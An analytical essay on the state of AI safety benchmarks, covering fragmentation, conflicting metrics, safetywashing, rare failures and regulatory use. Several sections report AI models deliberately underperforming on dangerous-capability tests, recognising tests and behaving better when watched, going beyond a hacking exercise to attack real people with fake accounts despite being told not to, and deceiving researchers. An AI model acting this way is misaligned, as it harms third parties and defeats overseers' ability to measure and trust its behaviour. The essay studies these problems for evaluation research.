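Duan hoped that companies would compete on safety if benchmarks made safety impressive. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements.

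Baack and colleagues write that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety. This is slightly too strong, because they classify two health benchmarks as covering safety as well as accuracy. But the developers were clearly competing for public attention mainly on mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

The 63.2% figure does not show that safety testing is fragmented, because Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report their safety tests. The figure would be the same even if every developer used the same safety benchmarks in its model cards.

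The study also shows that a benchmark can become popular without drawing researchers to the problem it was made for. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that are very hard to answer even with internet access. It was meant for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose answers people can't easily check. Developers mostly present it as a test of their models' knowledge and reasoning, and it became the second most popular benchmark in the study. A high score doesn't show that anyone has found a way to supervise the model.

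Criticism had little effect on benchmarks' popularity either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came after this report. This too counts against Duan's expectation that bad benchmarks would soon disappear, although Humanity's Last Exam measures capability, and a faulty safety benchmark might meet more resistance.

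### A catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018. The number of new benchmarks quadrupled to 57 in 2023, around the time of GPT-4's release, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke thinks the field has plenty of benchmarks but no shared way of measuring safety. The catalogue classes only seven of the 195 as "Popular" and lists the code repositories of 137 as stale.

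Benchmarks also use the same names for different measurements. In one, the "safety score" reflects whether a model withholds forbidden information. In another it reflects whether answers are safe for a particular user, and in a third it is a weighted measure of medical safety. Refusal metrics may reward a model for declining harmful requests, for answering harmless ones or for admitting uncertainty. A buyer who compares two such scores may be comparing different properties. Solanke gives examples of these inconsistencies but not a full count, so it is unclear how common they are.

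Conversely, one benchmark can produce several scores from nearly the same test. NESSiE, for example, uses pairs of cases in which the model should withhold a piece of information in one case and provide it in the other. NESSiE reports how often the model is safe, how often it is helpful, and how often it gets both cases in a pair right. If a model withholds correctly in 90 of 100 pairs, provides correctly in 90, and never fails both cases in the same pair, it gets 80 pairs completely right. This joint score is useful because a model that refuses everything gets zero. But the three scores come from the same cases and the same keyword matching, so they are not independent evidence.

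Solanke's catalogue is weaker evidence of fragmentation than it seems, because it counts benchmarks and not how often people use them. Suppose researchers used each of the seven popular benchmarks 200 times and each of the other 188 once. The seven would account for 88% of all use, and the field would be highly concentrated despite having 195 benchmarks. Some safety benchmarks are widely cited, such as AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions with more than 2,600 citations. To settle whether safety research is concentrated, someone would have to record which benchmarks its papers use and calculate the Gini coefficient of that use, as Koch, Denton and colleagues did for machine learning datasets.

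### How benchmark developers see their work

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. The interviewees described much the same aims as Duan, including measuring progress and comparing companies, but they often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks this way. One had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any model developer had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it, but lost the incentive when he heard nothing back.

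Only one of the five updated his benchmark regularly. He gives each dataset an expiry date because he assumes that new models will soon be trained on any prompt he publishes. This conflicts with the Center for AI Safety's advice to design benchmarks that never need updating. A fixed list of prompts keeps old and new scores comparable, but the comparison means little if the newer models have trained on the list. DARPA's speech programme kept moving to new tasks, which made its old and new scores harder to compare.

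The participants in industry did not use published benchmarks to make decisions about their own products. They relied on internal tests, usage records, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One suspected that companies published safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field, but their accounts give some reason to doubt that published benchmarks dominate safety work inside companies. They also show that any narrowing there would be hard to detect, because companies rarely share their internal tests. Outsiders can't tell whether those tests are more varied than the public ones or have the same gaps.

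### Many metrics in one form

One could conclude that safety research has no monoculture because it has no dominant metric. Almost every machine translation paper reported BLEU, whereas safety researchers can't agree on what a "safety score" is. On this view, safety research has too little standardisation, and a common metric would help.

But benchmarks with different metrics can still share a form. A typical safety benchmark is a fixed list of written prompts, mostly in English, scored by pass rate. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and 165 of the 195 in Solanke's catalogue cover only English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) finds English especially dominant in tests for some of the most serious dangers, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical,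 biological and nuclear weapons. Attackers can write in any language, and a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in another.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks and report similar gaps. Most benchmarks test text and neglect images, sound and video. They usually test a model once and on its own, although people use models over long periods and connect them to other software. Almost no benchmarks test corrigibility, which is whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

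The Center for AI Safety's advice helps explain why safety benchmarks commonly consist of a list of prompts and a pass rate. Someone who wants a cheap, fixed, automatic test with a single score will probably end up with that design. HarmBench, which Hendrycks co-wrote, follows much of the advice. A study of how people's behaviour changes after months of using a chatbot would go against most of it, because the study would be slow, would depend on human judgement and might not produce a score.

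The evidence that safety benchmarks share a form is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share a metric. Koch and Peterson's definition of a monoculture doesn't require everyone to use the same metric, so a field with hundreds of similar tests could still qualify. But the share of the field's work done in other ways would also have to be shrinking, and a catalogue of benchmarks can't show that.

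The form is also starting to change. Three of the newer benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue do more than count refusals:

- AuditBench uses models with hidden behaviours and measures how often an AI investigator finds them.
- PostTrainBench asks AI agents to improve a model with limited computing power and checks whether they cheat, for example by training on the test data.
- CoT-Control tests whether a model can manipulate its own written reasoning, which other tests miss if they look only at the final answer.

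All three still produce scores, so they widen the range of things that benchmarks measure without helping research that has no score.

### What else safety researchers work on

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the broadest count of such work, classified 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group proposed new algorithms and tested them experimentally. The second largest used simulations to develop safer ways of training AI agents. The third largest included benchmarks, datasets, and methods for finding weaknesses and for verifying that a system is safe. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was a separate category. About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

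The review also classified the papers by the risk they addressed. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest group of papers concerned undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or tampering with its own reward. Building benchmarks was one of several common activities, and nothing in the review suggests that it dominated the research.

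Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search on 1 November 2023, before HarmBench and AILuminate existed. They also left out most preprints and all discussions on online forums, where much safety research first appears. Because they grouped papers by their main contribution, a paper that proposed an algorithm and judged it entirely by a benchmark score would count as work on algorithms. Their review is most useful as a baseline for a later count.

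In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a "severe lack" of research on concrete policies for AI. Most of the benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue did not exist yet, so they can't have caused that shortage. Anyone who blames benchmarks for the neglect of a subject today would have to check whether researchers were already neglecting it before the benchmarks arrived.

Neither study tracked funding, which could show a different pattern from paper counts. Some safety work is expensive but produces few papers, for example investigating an incident in which an AI system caused harm, or writing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use). This work could lose its funding without much effect on the number of publications.

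### What would show crowding out

Counting benchmarks is not enough to tell whether AI safety research has narrowed, because other work may have grown just as fast. If other work's share fell, the field would be closer to a monoculture in Koch and Peterson's sense, but this could happen because newcomers were writing benchmark papers while existing researchers carried on as before.

To show that benchmarks crowd out other work, researchers would need to estimate how much of that work there would have been without them. One way is to compare subjects that gained a popular benchmark with subjects that did not. Suppose that in 2023 researchers published 40 papers on fraud and 40 on privacy that did not rely on benchmarks. A popular benchmark for fraud appeared in 2024, but none appeared for privacy. In 2026 researchers published 45 such papers on fraud and 60 on privacy. If the fraud work would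 otherwise have grown as fast as the privacy work, the benchmark displaced about 15 papers that year, even though the number of fraud papers rose.

This method is weak because it assumes that the two subjects would have grown equally without the benchmark. People may build benchmarks for subjects that are already changing, so researchers would need many such pairs and several years of data from before each benchmark appeared. They could also find that benchmarks broaden research. If Duan is right, a benchmark may bring people into a subject who then do other kinds of work on it.

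Records of individual decisions would be more direct evidence. Funders could publish their reasons for rejecting proposals, and conferences could release anonymous reviews. If safety reviewers often rejected incident studies for lacking a score on a standard test, as some translation reviewers insisted on BLEU, that would be strong evidence that benchmarks were displacing other work. Surveys could also ask researchers which projects they had dropped and why, since some of the lost work may not have been worth doing.

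### Benchmarks in law and procurement

Researchers find it harder to abandon a benchmark once a law or contract depends on it. Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research service, describe several roles for benchmarks in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 15, benchmarks are to inform the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Under Article 51 and Annex XIII, they help to decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which gives the models' developers extra duties. Early drafts of the Act's code of practice also listed benchmarks as one way for these developers to assess risks.

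The Act does not name a particular benchmark, so the EU can still change its tests. The danger is that regulators or standards bodies could later settle on one. Companies would then pay for whatever raised their scores on it, and researchers who could help would find jobs and grants more easily. Companies that had passed would have a reason to oppose a new test they might fail, and regulators might hesitate to adopt one because it would break the comparison with earlier years. Eriksson and colleagues describe a similar process in research as path dependency, in which dominant benchmarks reinforce some methods and goals and stifle others.

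TREC's organisers could close their most popular track at the end of a year because they answered mainly to the participants. Changing a legal standard based on a benchmark usually means consulting the companies it affects and giving them time to comply, which is slow compared with the release of new models. By the time the standard changes, developers may have trained on the test, or nearly every model may be passing it.

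A buyer could entrench a benchmark without any new law. Suppose a group of hospitals will buy only chatbots that AILuminate rates Very Good or better. The rule is convenient because an independent organisation runs the test and the hospitals don't need their own experts. But AILuminate's judges don't check whether medical advice is true. An accurate chatbot rated only Good would lose the contract to a less accurate one with a better grade. If other hospitals copied the rule, companies would have little commercial reason to pay for research on medical accuracy.

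Legal thresholds also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on a test. Eriksson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on harmless ones. A developer could use this technique to keep a model out of the systemic-risk category, much as it could raise a model's perplexity to stay within OpenAI's proposed limit.

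Eriksson and colleagues would prefer a standard way of checking whether a benchmark is trustworthy enough for a given use. They do not think regulators necessarily need standard benchmarks. A law could then state what it protects, such as patients' safety, and leave an agency to approve and retire the tests. The agency would need enough expertise to recognise a failing test, and companies would be less certain about what they had to pass. The agency could reduce that uncertainty by setting an expiry date when it approves each test, as one developer in Li and colleagues' study already does for his own datasets.

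## What changes when the thing measured is safety

Anyone who relies on a safety benchmark in a law or contract assumes that it measures safety about as well as the word error rate measured transcription. That assumption may be wrong, because people disagree about what safety is, serious failures may be too rare for a test to find, and a language model may recognise that it is taking a test.

### People disagree about what counts as safe

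In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Sobhan Lotfi and colleagues separate the question of whether machines can behave intelligently from the question of whether they can do so while remaining safe, understandable and aligned with what people want. When researchers test intelligence, the task usually determines the right answer. A photograph either shows a bird or doesn't, and the rules of Go exist before the game starts. But people have to decide what they want before anyone can measure whether a machine is safe, understandable and aligned.

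Fairness is one of their examples. They cite Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 result that some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a bank's program predicts which borrowers will default in two groups of 100. In both groups, it identifies 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the borrowers it flags do default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who will default | 50 | 20 |
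| Correct warnings | 40 | 16 |
| False warnings | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reliable borrowers who get a false warning | 20% | 5% |

The program treats the groups equally in two respects, but a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to get a false warning. Because the groups default at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all three figures. The bank could not work out which figure matters most by collecting more test data.

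Lotfi and colleagues worry that researchers will settle on substitute measures of safety, such as refusal rates, before anyone has checked that they track safety itself. Work that might have led to a better measure could then lose its funding and audience. They point out that the mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos later applied it to neural networks while trying to forecast politics. AI researchers could not have set a benchmark for this idea, because they didn't know they needed it.

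They answer five objections:

- Benchmarks helped to produce today's AI, so the system works. They reply that benchmarks selected among ideas that other researchers had kept alive for decades, and that success with capability is no evidence of success with safety.
- Nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented, so the claim is impossible to test. They concede that they can't name the losses, but compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential.
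- Protecting unusual research would shelter bad research. They would still judge it on rigour and clarity, fund it for a limited time and check the results afterwards.
- Rich laboratories already explore freely. They reply that a few companies would then choose which safety questions anyone studies.
- Safety needs more measurement. They agree, but don't want a metric to decide which research survives until someone has validated it.

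The conservation comparison is a reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't show how much to give up for it. The answer about measurement is more convincing, although it makes their position more moderate. A safety researcher could accept it and keep building benchmarks, as long as reviewers didn't demand a score from everyone.

Lotfi and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between capability and safety. Translation has no single right answer either, and DARPA's panel of professional translators struggled to agree on grades. Researchers still made progress, and they learned about BLEU's faults by comparing it with human ratings. Lotfi and colleagues also cite translation as a field where benchmarks delayed a better method, neural translation, which researchers had tried by 1997. Some safety questions do have clear answers, such as whether an AI agent deleted a file it was told to leave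 alone.

The difference in degree still seems large. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. They used Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

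Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content often did not, and many correlations were close to zero or negative. A buyer could therefore choose a different model depending on which bias benchmark they used. Desai and colleagues caution that the benchmarks may be sound and may disagree because the concepts have several parts. But they also found that benchmarks tended to agree more if they scored answers in the same way, for instance with an AI judge, than if they were supposed to measure the same thing.

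### When a more capable model scores as safer

A company could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general improvements as safety improvements. They tested how easily this could happen with existing benchmarks.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate the score, they put the test results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so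 that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes similar decisions about different social groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists manipulative prompts written by people | −0.31 |
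| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. GPQA, a science test designed for experiments on supervising AI, had a correlation of 0.78.

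The choice of metric can create such a correlation. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple case where a model always states the same confidence, it works out as

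Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it scores 0.10 because the second term rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

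The models in this study are old, but Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern among newer ones. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, although it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Refusal and over-refusal scores, by contrast, were clearly distinct and tended to move in opposite directions.

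One reply is that capability improves some kinds of safety. A model that knows more medicine should recommend fewer dangerous doses. A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability may therefore mean the benchmark measures a real safety property that developers will improve anyway. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the Safetywashing study, some safety properties improve as models grow. It recommends leaving those to capability researchers and spending safety budgets on problems that growth doesn't solve.

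That advice is sensible if the correlations last, but they may not. The same post notes that TruthfulQA was less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy may change in the same way. The correlations also can't show what caused the scores. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training. To show that a safety technique improved the scores, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without it.

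Even a real improvement in one kind of safety doesn't make a model safer overall. The models that avoided more misconceptions also tended to have more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

### Failures too rare for a test to find

One wrong word in 300 would have been an excellent result for a speech recogniser in DARPA's evaluations, but a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in one conversation in 300 would do so more than 3,000 times in a million conversations. Most benchmarks are too small to rule out failures much rarer than one in 300.

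Let p be a model's true failure rate, and suppose that n independent tests find no failures. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

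After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A rate that high would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true number could be zero, and the calculation doesn't show that 3,000 is likely. But a developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails no more than once in a million uses.

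This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and a random sample of real uses, and that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If the 1,000 tests are 100 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the wording never changes the result, the bound rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes real failures that were this rare. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A random check of 1,000 of these records would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in records the search had overlooked. It then searched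 about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The incidents were not independent, so one in 47,000 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. A thousand clean tests in a different set-up would not necessarily have ruled them out.

Testers can look for situations in which a model is likely to fail, rather than wait for rare failures to turn up by chance. Athalye and colleagues did something similar when they designed attacks for particular image classifiers. Searching this way finds failures with far fewer tests. But if the search finds nothing, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the tests were not a random sample of real uses. The developer then has to argue that the search was thorough, which is harder to express as a score.

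### Models that recognise a test

Unlike DARPA's speech recognisers, language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 0.6%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, although users would still see 1%.

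Models seem to be recognising tests more often. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for its own behavioural tests. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice in 43% of the tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

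A model can also behave worse if it thinks nothing around it is real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

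The model had often written that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this explained its behaviour. They took a summary of the model's earlier work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it directly about the situation.

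With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the seven models compared, six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

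These experiments all started from one incident, so they don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. They do expose a weakness in question-based benchmarks. Mythos 5 could have scored well on questions about whether the attack was acceptable, even though it carried out the attack during a long task.

Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, behaved much better in these experiments, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected more often that its alignment was being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the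 newer models' behaviour.

Testers can respond by making their simulations more realistic. DARPA's intrusion detection data shows how difficult this is, since its designers left clues in the traffic without noticing. Even a realistic simulation may not be enough. AISI noted that its earlier alignment tests might not reveal a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when it was confident of success.

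A test can still be useful after a model recognises it, because bad behaviour remains informative. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said the situation is simulated, since Mythos 5 said this about real people. Good behaviour in a recognised test is much weaker evidence.

### When a score decides whether to release a model

A poor safety result can now stop a product, whereas a low score on an ImageNet test only lowered a team's ranking. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety results. Gangwar (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that OpenAI had planned to release the model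 in October, and that the model had tried to deceive the company's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

This is good evidence that safety tests can affect a commercial decision. It also suggests that OpenAI looked at more than refusal rates, since deception and exceeding a task are different from answering a forbidden question. But OpenAI both tested the model and decided what counted as good enough, whereas NIST, which had no product to sell, did the scoring in DARPA's programmes.

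A pass mark also changes the effect of hill climbing. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it fails no more than 10 of 1,000 tests, and its current model has a true failure rate of 1.5%. That model would fail about 15 tests on average, but it has roughly a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes ten slightly different versions, all equally unsafe, and gives each a fresh set of tests, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will pass and an unsafe model will be released.

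The developer could reduce this risk by counting every attempt and requiring a better result after each failure. An outside tester could reserve a final set of tests for the version the developer wants to release.

Like a perplexity limit, a release test gives a company a commercial reason to fund safety research. But if a model fails and the company trains it on situations much like those in the test, the next version may behave better everywhere, or it may only have learned to recognise that kind of test. The company can't tell which by running the same test again.
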